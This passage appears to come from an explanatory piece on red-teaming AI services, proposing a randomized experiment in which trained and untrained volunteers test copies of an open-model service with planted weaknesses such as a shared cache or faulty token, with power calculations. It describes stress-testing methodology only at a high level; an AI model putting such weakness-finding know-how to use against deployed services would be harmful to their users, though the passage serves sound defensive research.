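These resources also overlap. GPT-6 Astra has learned a lot about medicine and computing, so its success isn't evidence that background knowledge is unnecessary. The ordinary program that found every flaw in the medical models also relied on its programmers' knowledge.

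### An experiment that would isolate training

Researchers could settle much of this question by randomly assigning volunteers to different training. Half would take a short course on tokenisers, caches and output layers. The others would spend the same time on general software testing, so that both groups got equal practice and encouragement. Everyone would then test identical copies of a service built on an open model, with planted weaknesses such as a shared cache or a faulty token.

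Some of the planted weaknesses would need to be ones the course doesn't help testers find, such as wrong medical advice. Otherwise the trained group would have an advantage built into the test, as Liu and Yang's program did. Some copies should have no planted weaknesses, because a course might also teach people to see faults that aren't there.

Suppose 20 per cent of untrained testers find a particular weakness and training raises this to 40 per cent. An experiment comparing trained and untrained testers would need about 82 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If training raised the rate only to 30 per cent, each group would need about 290 people.

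Giving half of each group an AI assistant would also be worthwhile. If untrained testers with an assistant did as well as trained ones, organisations could spend less on courses, but they would still need someone who could tell which of the assistant's reports were true.
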